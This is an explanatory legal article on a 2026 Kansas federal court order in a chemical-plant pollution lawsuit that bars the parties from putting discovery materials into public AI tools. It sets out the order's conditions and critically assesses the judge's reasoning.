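# Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals: The Court Order Barring Open AI Tools from Discovery

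## The lawsuit and the rules for sharing evidence before trial

On 25 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Angel D. Mitchell of the federal district court in Kansas tightened the rules for handling evidence in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.*, a pollution lawsuit. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must give the other relevant documents and information. Mitchell barred both sides from putting anything either side produces in discovery, confidential or not, into a public AI tool. They may still use closed, secure AI tools on certain conditions.

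The order governs only this case. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) states that neither this decision nor a similar one, *Morgan v. V2X*, prohibits AI use in litigation, although its headline and others call the order a ban.

### Two proposed class actions about one chemical plant

The plant, at 5200 Speaker Road in Kansas City, Kansas, has operated since December 1960. Law360's *Allyson E. Cunningham (Kansas City, MO)*, a list of one lawyer's cases, dates the first suit to 30 June 2025. On 1 October 2025 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint and a companion suit, *Tucker v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.*, and the court later consolidated the two cases. The original complaint misspelled the lead plaintiff's name as "Jefferies", so the case appears under both spellings.

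Both suits are proposed class actions, in which a few named people ask to sue on behalf of a much larger group. A judge must first certify that group, and as of spring 2026 the court had certified neither class.

Seven people are suing in *Jeffries*. In the *Plaintiffs First Amended Issue Class Action Complaint* (2025) from Milberg, one of their law firms, they allege that the plant has released a mixture of toxic chemicals over the surrounding neighbourhoods for more than sixty years. They put the most emphasis on ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas that the plant uses to make surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents and emulsifiers. They also list formaldehyde, tetrachloroethylene and vanadium, among others. The plaintiffs say that they, or the dead relatives they represent, lived within three miles of the plant for long periods. Ellsworth William Jeffries III learned in 2020 that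 he had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Autumn Johnson is suing for the estate of her son, who died of leukaemia before he was four.

The plaintiffs' claims include negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death and strict liability. Strict liability would make the companies pay for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity even if they had taken every precaution. The plaintiffs want compensation and punitive damages. Their proposed class is limited to people who lived, worked full time or went to school within 2.5 miles of the plant for at least a year and have since received one of six kinds of diagnosis, including breast cancer, lung cancer and miscarriage. They estimate that the class has more than 500 members. They ask for an "issue class", in which the court would settle the common questions once (how much the plant emitted, whether the companies were negligent and whether these chemicals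 can cause these diseases). Later proceedings would determine what made each person ill.

*Tucker* covers neighbours who are not currently ill. Vanessa Tucker lived just over 1.5 miles from the plant from 1977 to 2006 and has none of the listed conditions. In Milberg's *F.R.C.P. 23(b) Class Action Complaint* (2025), she seeks only an injunction, not money damages. The injunction would make the companies pay for a court-supervised medical monitoring programme, with baseline health checks, blood tests for traces of ethylene oxide and periodic cancer screening. This class is estimated at more than 35,000 people.

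The plaintiffs are suing the companies that have owned or run the plant. They say the North American arm of Philips, the Dutch electronics group, controlled it from 1961 to 1981, and Elementis Chemicals, part of a British group, controlled it from 1981 to 2001. They are also suing the Dutch and British parent companies. Harcros Chemicals, which went private in a management buyout in 2001, runs the plant today. The plaintiffs say the site was using ethylene oxide by 1965, when it added a plant for the process that consumes the chemical.

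No court has found these allegations true, and some of the numbers behind them are weaker evidence than they appear. The plaintiffs cite the plant's 2021 score of 6,470,152 in a federal screening model, against a median of 2,369 for its type of facility. The Environmental Protection Agency built the model to rank sites for closer study, and a score in it does not measure anyone's chance of falling ill. The plaintiffs also say that people near the plant die about 20 years younger than people a few miles west. The Ohio State University report they rely on gives an average age at death of roughly 59 to 62 in many central neighbourhoods and 71 to 81 further west, so the gap could be as small as nine years. A comparison between neighbourhoods also cannot separate the effects of the plant's emissions from those of poverty and poor housing, both of which the plaintiffs describe at length.

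### Discovery, protective orders and clawback

The plaintiffs need company records that show what the stacks emitted in years such as 1970 or 1995, what the managers knew about it, and what they decided not to tell the neighbours. They can get these records through discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, is not privileged, and is proportional to the needs of the case. The other side searches its files, withholds privileged material (mostly confidential communications with its lawyers and papers its side prepared for the litigation), and hands over the rest. This case is likely to involve a large number of documents because it covers three successive operators and six decades of operations.

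Each side ends up with a lot of information about its opponent's business that has nothing to do with the dispute. A company that finds one relevant paragraph in a forty-page report normally has to produce all forty pages. Mitchell cited an earlier Kansas ruling, *Ritchie v. Wal-Mart Stores East*, for the point that a party ordinarily may not black out passages on its own just because they are irrelevant.

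Unless a court orders otherwise, a party may generally do as it likes with what it receives in discovery, including showing it to a journalist. Courts usually restrict this with a protective order. Rule 26(c) allows a judge to issue one for "good cause", to protect someone from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, has called the good-cause standard "highly flexible". The two sides often agree on terms and send the judge a joint draft, a procedure that the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas describes in its *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*.

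Under an ordinary protective order, the party that produces a document stamps it "Confidential" if it contains, for example, a trade secret or medical details. The stamp limits who on the other side may see the document and what they may do with it. Unstamped documents are not subject to those limits. The system is rough because the producing party has to make thousands of stamping decisions quickly and will get some wrong.

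*Jeffries* already had an order of this kind, and the parties had fought over AI before the judge issued it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order*, the first version restricted AI use only for Confidential Information, meaning material stamped as such, and in practice confined that material to closed tools. The companies then asked Mitchell to extend the same terms to all discovery materials, stamped or not. The plaintiffs objected, and Mitchell sided with the companies. That extension makes the ruling unusual, and the law firm Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* called it a "more expansive approach" than the one in *Morgan*.

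Much of the argument depended on clawback, the procedure for recovering a privileged document that a party has handed over by mistake. Such a document might be an email in which a company's lawyer assesses its chances of losing. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B), the party that produced the document notifies the recipients and explains why it is privileged. The recipients must then promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and every copy they have, and must not use it until the judge has settled any dispute about the privilege claim. If they have already passed it on, they must take reasonable steps to get it back.

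Accidentally showing a privileged document to an opponent can waive the privilege, meaning the owner gives up the right to keep the document secret. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits this risk. Under Rule 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure does not waive the privilege if the owner took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Under Rule 502(d), a judge can order in advance that disclosure in the case will not waive the privilege, which avoids later arguments about whether those steps were reasonable.

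All of this assumes that the recipient can find the copies. That is a fair assumption for a paper file or an email attachment. The companies argued that it no longer holds once someone has submitted the document to a public AI service that trains on what its users send.

### Open and closed AI tools

The parties and the judge used "open tool" to mean a public AI service whose provider may keep what users submit and use it to train its models. Mitchell also called such tools "open loop". A closed tool keeps submitted material secure, does not use it to train models that other customers share, and allows its deletion. The distinction depends on how the data is handled, so the same underlying model can be used in both an open service and a closed one. "Open" here does not refer to the company OpenAI or to open-source software. A law firm that downloads a freely available model and runs it on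 its own secure server is using a closed tool.

The distinction between open and closed AI tools comes from the protective order's conditions on matters such as security, training and deletion. "Closed" is shorthand for a tool that can meet those conditions. Mitchell did not try to define the distinction in technical terms.

Lawyers have good reasons to want AI for discovery, because reading documents accounts for much of the expense. Someone has to decide whether each document is relevant, privileged or useful, and in a big case this can take a team of lawyers months. For more than a decade, lawyers have used software to do some of this work, a practice called technology-assisted review. In its classic form, lawyers label a sample of documents, and a program learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance.

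Generative AI, which writes text in answer to a plain-language request, can do more than the older tools. Mitchell thought it "indisputable" that it may automate many slow tasks, such as speeding up document review, summarising, logging privileged documents, identifying important people and organisations, building a timeline from the evidence and drafting questions for witnesses. According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), another federal court, in northern California, applied its existing principles for technology-assisted review to generative AI in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026. On WilmerHale's reading, parties will probably also be allowed to narrow a document set with search terms before they give it to the AI.

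The tools' speed also makes them risky in careless hands. Dragging a folder of an opponent's documents into a chatbot takes seconds and feels like using a word processor, but it sends the documents to another company's computers. Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don’t Let AI Violate the Court’s Protective Order* (2026), a notice from a malpractice insurer, warns that a court may treat such an upload as disclosure to a third party, even if the lawyer only wanted to save time. An insurer has an interest in cautious customers, but the warning seems sound where a protective order limits access to specified people.

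### The force of the order and the state of the case

A magistrate judge is a federal judge appointed by the judges of a district for a fixed term to handle part of their work. In civil cases, magistrate judges often handle discovery disputes, while a district judge makes the decisions that can end the case. The district judge in this case is Kathryn H. Vratil, whose initials appear beside Mitchell's in the case number.

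Mitchell's order binds the parties to the two consolidated suits, and their lawyers must follow it. A party that breaks it risks sanctions. The order does not bind anyone in other lawsuits, and no other judge has to follow it, in Kansas or elsewhere. Other judges may still find it persuasive, particularly since the companies presented the question as one that no court had decided.

Under Rule 72(a), a party that disagrees with a magistrate judge's discovery ruling has 14 days from service of the order to file objections with the district judge. In *Jeffries*, that put the deadline at about 8 April 2026. The district judge must change or set aside any part of the ruling that is "clearly erroneous or is contrary to law". This test is hard to meet on a question like good cause, because the magistrate judge has wide discretion and the district judge may not overturn the ruling merely because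 another answer looks better. A party that misses the deadline cannot raise the error later, but it can still ask for an amendment if circumstances change, since protective orders can be revised while a case is pending. The companies obtained the March ruling by requesting such an amendment.

The larger dispute since then has been over time limits. On 9 April 2026 the court ruled on a statute of repose, a law that cuts off claims a fixed number of years after the defendant acted, even if the victim could not yet have known of any injury. Faegre Drinker's *Interplay Between Statutes of Repose and Statutes of Limitations in Latent Disease Exposure Claims* (2026) presents the decision as a sign of how powerful such laws are against claims over diseases that take decades to appear. Mealey's *Judge: Plaintiffs Sufficiently Plead Some Toxic Exposure Claims, Others Barred* (2026) describes what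 is evidently the same ruling. A ten-year limit barred some claims, but others went ahead because the plaintiffs had alleged enough about ethylene oxide and its effects. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the remaining plaintiffs must still prove their allegations.

Two plaintiffs then seem to have tried for an early appeal. Mealey's *10th Circuit Denies Kansas Law Toxic Tort Repose Exception Appeal* (2026), dated 9 September, reports that the appeals court refused to hear an appeal by two people who accuse the owners and operators of a Kansas facility of exposing them to carcinogens. They had asked whether an exception for slow-developing diseases applies to claims about air pollution. The notice names no company, but the facts fit *Jeffries* closely. Such a refusal leaves the question undecided, and the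 plaintiffs can normally raise it again after a final judgment.

None of this affected the AI order. By early December 2026, there were no public reports of an objection to it, a change to it or a second AI ruling in the case. The order is probably still in force as Mitchell wrote it, though an objection to a discovery order can sit on a court's docket for months without anyone outside the case writing about it.

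## What the order requires before a party may use an AI tool

The Kansas court's standard form for protective orders contains a mild, optional AI rule. The first protective order in *Jeffries* had a stricter rule for Confidential Information, and in March 2026 Mitchell extended it to everything produced in discovery.

Public coverage of the case does not reproduce the amended order. Outsiders know its conditions mainly from the March memorandum of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, where Mitchell summarized in one sentence a clause that runs across three pages of the first order. The summary gives the substance of each condition but leaves out details such as deadlines.

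### The optional paragraph in the Kansas form

The form is a model order that parties can adapt to their case. The September 2025 version, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders for the District of Kansas*, had nothing about AI. The court added a paragraph about AI in a revision that Robinson's *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (2026) dates to 31 December 2025. It announced the change a month later in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to Local Rules* (2026), along with a standing order on the use of AI to prepare court filings.

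The new paragraph, 6(d), covers Confidential Information only. It applies to the "receiving party", meaning the side that got the document from its opponent, and to anyone working for that side, such as an expert or a software vendor. If any of them submits Confidential Information to an AI tool, the receiving party must ensure three things:

1. It can delete the material from the tool when the litigation ends.
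2. Nobody without permission to see Confidential Information can get at what went into the tool or what came out.
3. Whoever uses the tool does so in a secure environment.

When the litigation does end, the party has to carry out the deletion.

Parties may leave out the AI paragraph, but they are still supposed to discuss whether anyone plans to use AI on Confidential Information and which tools they would use. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas attaches no presumption to its wording, so either side can propose stricter or looser terms. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, another Kansas case, the parties replaced the duty to "ensure" the safeguards with a duty to "first certify in writing" that they were in place.

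The same revision lets a party choose whether to return or destroy stamped documents at the end of a case. The September form normally required the party to return them and allowed it to destroy them only in certain situations. The December form gives no reason for the change, but the change suits AI tools, because a user can delete a file from a provider's server but cannot sensibly return it.

The paragraph applies to "any" AI tool without defining the term, so it would seem to cover older document-ranking software as well as chatbots. The form also counts summaries and descriptions as copies if they contain Confidential Information, so a party must eventually return or destroy an AI-written summary of a stamped document, just like the document itself. Lawyers may keep their own work product as long as it does not repeat large parts of a stamped document word for word. It is unclear which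 of these rules would govern a summary that a lawyer got from a chatbot.

Beyond that early discussion, the form does not require a party to tell its opponent before it uses a tool. It also does not mention training. A tool that trained a shared model on a stamped document would probably fail the deletion test, but the party would have to infer this.

### The conditions in the first *Jeffries* order

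Paragraph 8 of the first protective order in *Jeffries* filled both gaps.

A party that intends to use a particular AI tool must tell the other parties and give them an opportunity to object. Law360's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026) adds that the amended order requires written notice before the party uses the tool. In Mitchell's summary, the duty applies to a particular tool, so one notice per product should cover every batch of documents. The summary does not specify how long the others have to object or whether the party may start work in the meantime, so a careful lawyer would wait. If the parties cannot settle an objection, it would presumably go to Mitchell, since the Kansas court's usual procedure for disputes over protective orders is for the parties to confer and then ask for a conference with the judge.

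Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, sorts the AI clauses of several federal courts into four models and finds a chance to object only in *Jeffries*. This step lets an opponent challenge a tool before any documents reach it, which matters a great deal if, as the companies argued, nobody can undo a bad upload. Bush, a partner at the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, also warns that it can slow a case down. It also reveals to each side what software the other side's lawyers use, which some lawyers would rather keep private.

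The party must also ensure that it uses the tool in a secure environment. Neither the form nor Mitchell's summary defines "secure", but at a minimum it presumably means that outsiders cannot get into the system and only authorised people have accounts. Favro, in *A New eDiscovery Frontier*, would also require the provider to prevent its own staff from reading what users submit. This is a lawyer's interpretation of what several courts have ordered, and Mitchell's summary does not include that requirement. *Jeffries* has no detailed definition of a closed tool. Nelson Mullins' *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (2026) uses the one in a later New York order, *Velez v. OnePlus*.

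The order also bars anyone from using Confidential Information to train or improve an AI tool, unless the tool is used exclusively in this lawsuit. This exception allows technology-assisted review, which a complete ban on training would have prohibited. For example, the plaintiffs' lawyers can train a program to find documents about ethylene oxide leaks, but the vendor cannot then reuse the trained program for another client. The word "improve" probably also covers a provider that uses customers' documents to adjust its product without training it.

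A party that trains a tool for this case must keep the information it used from anyone not authorised to see Confidential Information, and must destroy that information once the litigation is over. Mitchell's summary refers to destroying "that information", which leaves some doubt about whether the party must also destroy the trained program. Bush assumes it must, which is the safer reading because a program trained on documents may retain parts of them.

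Bush also thinks destruction may be impractical if a tool mixes training data from several cases. That problem seems to arise only if a party has already broken the training rule, because such a tool is not used exclusively in this action and the party should never have given it the documents.

Whether or not any training took place, the party must ensure that all Confidential Information is removed from its AI tools at the end of the case. Under the Kansas form, a case ends with a settlement or a final judgment or order, once all appeals are over. If the *Jeffries* order follows the form on this, the end could be years away. The party therefore needs a record of every place the material went, including its experts' accounts, and a provider that will still be able to delete the material then. Even a careful user may be unable to verify the deletion. According to Robinson, the defendant in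 *Airbnb* admitted that he could not certify how his provider's retention and backup systems worked.

### Why open tools fail the conditions

Mitchell wrote that these conditions "effectively require" closed tools, although none of them names a product or mentions open tools. An open tool's provider trains its model for all its users, so the tool is not used exclusively in this lawsuit, which is enough to rule it out. The user also cannot ensure that material is deleted once it has gone into training, and Favro notes that this undermines the usual duty to return or destroy documents.

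Under the Kansas guidelines, a protective order may not bind people outside the case, so the court cannot use one to give orders to an AI provider. Outsiders can sign an agreement to follow the order. An expert witness will do this, but the company behind a free chatbot is unlikely to do it for one user's lawsuit. The party therefore has to find a tool whose provider has already made the promises the order requires.

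Some chatbots let users turn off training, but that addresses only one of the order's conditions. Whether a chatbot meets the security and deletion conditions depends on the product's terms. An expensive business product can also fail to meet the order's requirements if its provider trains shared models on customers' documents.

### What the March amendment changed

In March, Mitchell adopted a draft order that the companies had attached to their motion. The order keeps these conditions but applies them to "Discovery Materials," a term that covers information as well as documents.

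The amendment also affects parties that never planned to use an open tool. Under the first order, a party could load unstamped documents into a closed review platform without telling anyone. Now it must give notice, allow time for objections and delete the documents at the end. Mitchell's statement that the change "only prohibits using open AI Tools" fairly describes what parties can no longer do, but it omits the added requirements for closed tools.

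Some of the conditions fit unstamped documents poorly. A limit on who may see the material has little effect on documents that anyone may see. The Kansas form requires a party to return or destroy only stamped documents when the case ends. If the *Jeffries* order has the same rule, the plaintiffs may keep an unstamped report in their files indefinitely but must delete it from their AI tool.

It is also unclear what the companies may do with their own files. Read literally, the definition includes a document that Harcros has produced and still uses every day. It would be strange if handing over a copy stopped Harcros from putting the original into any software it likes. The Kansas form avoids this problem because its AI paragraph applies only to the receiving party. The companies told Mitchell that their proposal "applies equally to all parties", so they plainly may not put the plaintiffs'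 documents into an open tool, but this does not settle whether they may put in their own.

The amendment's breadth is in tension with the court's drafting guidelines, which call for narrow categories of protected material, such as medical records or tax returns, and treat "all business records" as too broad. But the guidelines are for orders that the parties agree on, and Mitchell decided this one after a contested motion.

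### An unstamped inspection report

Suppose Harcros produces a report on a 1995 inspection of the plant's storage tanks. The report contains no trade secrets or medical details, so Harcros does not stamp it confidential. A lawyer for the plaintiffs wants to know what it shows about leaks.

The lawyer may not paste the document into a free chatbot whose provider trains on users' messages, though the first order would have allowed this. The amended order covers information as well as documents, so pasting a single paragraph or a retyped table of readings is probably barred too. Blacking out the workers' names would not be enough either, since Mitchell found the plaintiffs' proposal to redact some personal details inadequate.

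A closed review platform is acceptable if the lawyer first gives the other parties written notice and a chance to object. The vendor must keep the report secure and must not use it to improve products for other customers. When the case ends, the lawyer must make sure the vendor deletes it.

Running the report through a model on the law firm's own server is probably the easiest way to satisfy the conditions, because the report never leaves the firm. Nelson Mullins points out that the *Velez* order lists self-hosted models among its examples of permitted systems. The lawyer still has to give notice, because a self-hosted model is an AI tool. At the end of the case, the firm must delete the report, and it should also delete saved conversations and any search index that contains the report's text. If the firm has trained the model further on the report, it may use that version only for this lawsuit.

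The lawyer may post the whole report on a public website. The companies conceded that their proposal did not prevent this, or stop the parties from giving unstamped documents to the media, as long as the parties follow the law and professional rules. The plaintiffs argued that a restriction with such an exception made little sense, but Mitchell disagreed.

The lawyer may also attach the report to a court filing, but asking a public chatbot to draft an argument from the report would mean submitting the report to the chatbot.

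The memorandum does not address whether, once the report is on a website or in the court's public records, the lawyer could download that copy and give it to the chatbot. Mitchell relied on a Supreme Court decision, *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, under which a protective order should not restrict information that a party gets from other sources. If the plaintiffs obtained the same report from a regulator through a public records request, they could probably use any tool they liked. A lawyer who publishes a discovery document in order to download it again has a much weaker claim to an independent source, and a judge could well treat this as evasion.

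If Harcros had stamped the report "Confidential", the answers for the three AI tools would be the same. But the lawyer could not post the report on a website. To file it in court, the lawyer would have to redact it or ask permission to file it under seal.

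## Why the judge found the restriction justified

The order lets a lawyer post an inspection report online but not paste it into a free chatbot, and the companies had to justify that restriction. In the March memorandum of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, Mitchell concluded that they had. Her result is defensible, but several of her arguments are weak, and she did not use some stronger ones.

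### The good-cause test

Mitchell's brief statement of the legal test describes Rule 26(c)(1) and repeats the Tenth Circuit's remark that the standard is "highly flexible" because it must account for every interest at stake.

She took that remark from Hartz (2008), in *Rohrbough v. Harris*, an appeal arising from the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School. The killers' parents had testified in private before the lawsuits settled, and an expert on youth violence wanted to read the transcripts. The trial judge kept them sealed for 20 years. An injured student appealed but lost for not giving the appeals court the transcripts it needed to review the decision. Judge Hartz took the words "highly flexible" from an earlier case about Microsoft and never had to apply them. *Rohrbough* therefore shows that a judge has wide discretion, but it gives little guidance on how much proof a party must bring.

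In *Gulf Oil v. Bernard* (1981), the Supreme Court required "a particular and specific demonstration of fact" instead of stock assertions. Mitchell quoted that requirement right before the *Rohrbough* remark in *Duncan v. City of Topeka*, which she decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas on 13 December 2024. In *Jeffries*, she quoted only *Rohrbough*.

Other authorities are just as demanding. In *Confidential Discovery*, a Federal Judicial Center pocket guide, Reagan (2012) puts the burden "at all times" on the party seeking protection and says that broad claims of harm without specific examples are not enough. In *Kendall State Bank v. Archway Insurance Services, LLC*, a Kansas judge faulted the defendants for not showing how disclosure would cause a "clearly defined" or "serious" injury.

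*Duncan* shows the effect the stricter wording can have. Topeka police officers shot and killed Taylor Lowery in 2022, and in the lawsuit over his death, the city and the officers wanted to treat all video from body cameras and interviews as confidential. Mitchell refused because they had made "no particularized showing" of harm. She did let them protect contact details, birth dates and footage of children, and she asked for no expert evidence on those. She wanted a link between a particular kind of information and a particular kind of harm. It was enough that leaked personal details can lead to identity theft or harassment, and that a police shooting can provoke strong feelings.

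In *Jeffries* the companies drew that link for some of their documents, but not for the unstamped ones as a whole. But the order the city wanted in *Duncan* would have kept the footage from the public, while the *Jeffries* amendment mainly takes away one way of processing documents. It is reasonable to ask for less proof when the restriction is lighter, though Mitchell did not say she was doing so.

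### The "umbrella" objection

The plaintiffs called the companies' proposal an "umbrella" order, a kind that courts disfavour. Mitchell cited a 2016 Kansas decision, *Mann v. Con-Way Freight*, and defined such an order as one that treats all discovery as protected before the court or the parties have reviewed any of it. She held that the proposal was not an umbrella order because the parties would still go through the documents to decide which ones to stamp "Confidential".

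That answer doesn't address the restriction the plaintiffs were complaining about. The stamping review determines who may see a document, but the amended order keeps every document out of open AI tools, whatever the reviewers find. On AI, the order does exactly what Mitchell's definition describes.

Lawyers use the label for two different things, so it matters less than it seems to. Reagan treats "umbrella" and "blanket" as names for the ordinary kind of order, in which each side stamps its own confidential documents. Courts accept such orders in big cases because nobody could get a separate ruling on every document. The protection is also provisional, because the producing party has to justify a stamp if the other side challenges it. The AI rule in *Jeffries* has no obvious equivalent, since there is no stamp to challenge. A plaintiff who wants to put one harmless report into a chatbot would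 apparently have to ask Mitchell to change the order.

The ruling is harder to reconcile with the guidelines of the judge's own court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The court asks parties for narrow categories and tells them that a protective order must not cover documents that are public or that nobody previously kept confidential. In its form, the court suggests that parties explain how disclosure would cause "a clearly defined and very serious injury". The amendment plainly covers material that meets neither standard, such as a public permit that Harcros produces.

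The court wrote these guidelines for agreed orders, but contested orders also require good cause. In *Matson v. Kansas*, a judge of the same court noted that good cause must exist for the entire order, whether or not the parties agree on its terms. It would be odd for a court to demand more when both sides want an order than when one side opposes it.

Mitchell could have answered the objection directly. The documents that should worry the companies most are the ones they forget to stamp, such as a lawyer's email accidentally included among thousands of maintenance records. No list of categories can protect those, because the company does not know they are there, and that is a real reason for a rule covering the whole production. The order also forbids fairly little outright, even though it covers so many documents.

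### Whether the harm was speculative

The plaintiffs' best argument was that the companies had not backed up their worries with enough evidence. The companies had filed no affidavit (a sworn statement) from a cybersecurity expert and had given no specific examples of documents that would cause trouble in an open tool. The plaintiffs called the companies' worries "speculative fears untethered to any concrete showing of harm". The companies replied that the question was new, and that the policies and other documents cited in their motion showed how carefully people need to handle data when using public AI tools.

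Mitchell sided with the companies largely because the plaintiffs never directly addressed the claims that nobody can practically retrieve or delete data once an open tool has learned from it, and that open tools could expose information about critical infrastructure to criminals. The plaintiffs called the arguments speculative and moved on to their comparison with a website. Mitchell accepted the claim about retrieving and deleting data without examining whether it is technically right. She cited no technical study and no AI product's terms of service.

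Deciding the motion this way has some merit, because judges depend on the two sides to test each other's claims, and a chatbot company plausibly does train on what its users type. On Favro's reading, the judge based the ruling on the known behaviour of public tools, which was enough to establish the risk.

But training is only one of the steps needed for an unstamped document to do damage through a model. The document has to contain something sensitive, someone has to upload it, the model has to retain it in a usable form, and the wrong person has to get it out. (A thief could also take it directly from the provider's stored files, but that risk does not depend on training.) Mitchell discussed no evidence about how likely the steps after training are.

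The judge was stricter with the plaintiffs than with the companies. She rejected the plaintiffs' objection about cost partly because they had not tried to put a figure on it. Yet she mentioned no figure from the companies for the likelihood or size of the harm, though they had the burden of proof. *Rohrbough* also went against the side that left a gap in the record, but in that case, that side had the burden of proof.

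The trial judge in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court precedent Mitchell used on free speech, was stricter. A religious group wanted to stop two newspapers from publishing what they learned about it in discovery. The judge at first refused to issue a protective order because the group's factual claims were too conclusory, and granted one only after members submitted affidavits describing threatening letters and phone calls, and assaults at the group's headquarters.

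Some of the harm in *Jeffries* also has a simpler remedy. The companies worried that an upload might waive privilege or confidentiality. An order under Rule 502(d) can remove the risk of waiver for privileged documents. Under the Kansas form, a party that forgets to stamp a document confidential keeps its claim if it speaks up within a set number of days after noticing. Neither remedy gets the information back, so the companies would still have had to worry about leaks, but that is a smaller worry than the one they described.

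The record was thin, so a later court could easily distinguish the ruling. In a later case, a plaintiff could file a declaration about a specific product, explaining when the provider deletes chats and whether users can switch training off. The judge would then have a factual dispute to decide. Sidley advises lawyers for producing parties to present the risks as "concrete and significant harms". That is sound advice, since the next opponent may contest those risks more strongly.

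### The free-speech objection

The plaintiffs also argued that the First Amendment gives them a right to use and share nonconfidential documents, including with open AI tools. They have a right of this kind by default. As Mitchell noted in *Duncan*, the Tenth Circuit held in 1984 that parties may share what they get in discovery "absent a valid protective order". *Seattle Times* governs whether such an order is valid.

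The religious group in that case was the Aquarian Foundation, which had fewer than 1,000 members and believed that a medium could talk to the dead. Its leader, Rhinehart, sued the newspapers over a series of articles about him. In discovery, the newspapers demanded the names of the group's donors and members. The trial judge made the group hand over five years of donors' names and some information about its membership, but barred the newspapers from publishing any of this or using it outside the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the newspapers' argument that they had a right to publish it.

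Its reasoning starts from how the newspapers got the names. They had them only because a court had forced the group to give them up, and nobody has a free-speech right to that kind of access in the first place. Discovery also takes place mostly in private, so restricting it does not close off a traditional source of public information. And the newspapers could still print the same names if they found them some other way. Against this fairly small loss, the Court set the danger that people would use lawsuits to dig up damaging private information about each other. It held that a protective order does not violate the First Amendment if it meets three conditions:

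- The court has found good cause for it.
- It applies only to pretrial discovery in a civil case.
- It leaves people free to share the same information if they get it from another source.

The *Jeffries* amendment seems to pass the free-speech test if the companies showed good cause, which is also the question in the rest of the ruling. The amendment applies to what the parties produce in discovery and does not appear to restrict copies obtained elsewhere. The free-speech objection therefore doesn't change the outcome, because without good cause the plaintiffs would prevail on that ground alone.

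The companies' concession about publishing made the question even easier. The newspapers in *Seattle Times* lost even though they could not publish the donors' names at all, whereas the plaintiffs in *Jeffries* can publish every unstamped document they receive, within the usual legal and professional limits. Asking a chatbot to summarise a report also seems closer to reading than to addressing an audience, as a newspaper does when it prints a story.

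*Seattle Times* could still have helped the plaintiffs. The order in that case rested on sworn evidence and covered specific categories of information: the group's finances and the names and addresses of its members, donors and clients. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, wrote separately that the group's interests in privacy and religious freedom were strong enough to justify the order. *Seattle Times* therefore strongly supports a judge's power to restrict discovery materials, but gives weaker support for restricting all of them at once on general grounds.

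Calling for a tougher test does not help the plaintiffs. The newspapers had asked the Court to require a compelling interest, rule out "speculation and conjecture", and make judges look for less intrusive alternatives. The Court thought this would limit trial judges' discretion too much.

### The comparison with a website

The concession that the plaintiffs may show an unstamped document to anyone helped the companies on free speech, but it weakens their argument about harm. It is hard to see how keeping such a document out of a chatbot protects anything. The plaintiffs themselves argued that putting a document into an open tool does no more harm than posting it on a website.

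Mitchell was not persuaded. She wrote that widely available AI tools create the opportunity for "a centralized repository that makes information available to the public" on a scale that did not exist before. She added that the tools pose real security risks, including the inability to claw back information.

Posting a report on a public website seems at least as risky as uploading it to a chatbot, both in scale and in the difficulty of clawing it back, so neither concern distinguishes the two very well. AI developers collect huge amounts of text from public web pages to train their models, so a posted report can also end up in training data, possibly at several companies instead of one. Search engines and archives may copy it as well. The lawyer can take the page down but cannot recall the copies. Anyone who finds the page can also read it, whereas other users of a chatbot cannot normally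 open a file that a stranger uploaded. They would have to get the model to reproduce it or break into the provider's systems.

A better reply is that AI review is attractive because a lawyer can upload thousands of documents before anyone has read them. Mitchell came close to this point later in the memorandum when she warned about the "wholesale submission" of discovery materials. People usually publish documents deliberately and a few at a time. Someone has normally read a report before a lawyer posts it on a website, and would probably notice if it were a letter from Harcros's lawyers. A privileged email produced by mistake is much more likely to reach a chatbot in a bulk upload than to reach a website, so the restriction probably prevents some leaks that the freedom to publish would not cause.

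This argument only justifies a limit on bulk uploads, but the order goes further. Even a lawyer who has read the whole 1995 inspection report and found nothing sensitive may not paste it into a free chatbot. A narrower rule could have barred only documents that nobody had reviewed. That rule would have been harder to police, because the companies could not know who had read what, so a judge could sensibly prefer the simpler one. But the only narrower option Mitchell discussed was the plaintiffs' offer to redact some personal details.

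### Whether parties would hold documents back

Mitchell's last argument was that limiting everyone to closed tools would lead to fuller productions. If the other side could upload every unstamped document to an open tool, including irrelevant passages, she wrote, parties who feared exposure "may err on the side of under-producing" or ask for heavy redactions.

The judge cited no evidence for this prediction. The only case she cited in that passage, the *Ritchie* ruling on redactions, dates from 2020, before chatbots were a concern for lawyers. The prediction is also missing from her summary of the companies' arguments. It may have been her own idea, in which case the plaintiffs had no chance to respond to it.

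Experience with ordinary protective orders gives the judge's reasoning some support. Reagan writes that they "grease the wheels of discovery" in many cases, because parties are often more willing to hand over documents when doing so does not necessarily make the contents public. The trial judge in *Seattle Times* similarly worried that people might not go to court at all if it meant publicity.

Both observations are about orders that keep information secret, though. In *Jeffries*, an unstamped document can still go to a newspaper, so a company nervous about publicity has as much reason to hold it back as before. The AI rule removes only the extra worry about chatbots, and Mitchell offered no measure of how large that worry is. Bloomberg Government and Berman and Copeland (2026), in *Can 'Non-Confidential' Discovery Materials be Uploaded?*, repeat her prediction without adding evidence.

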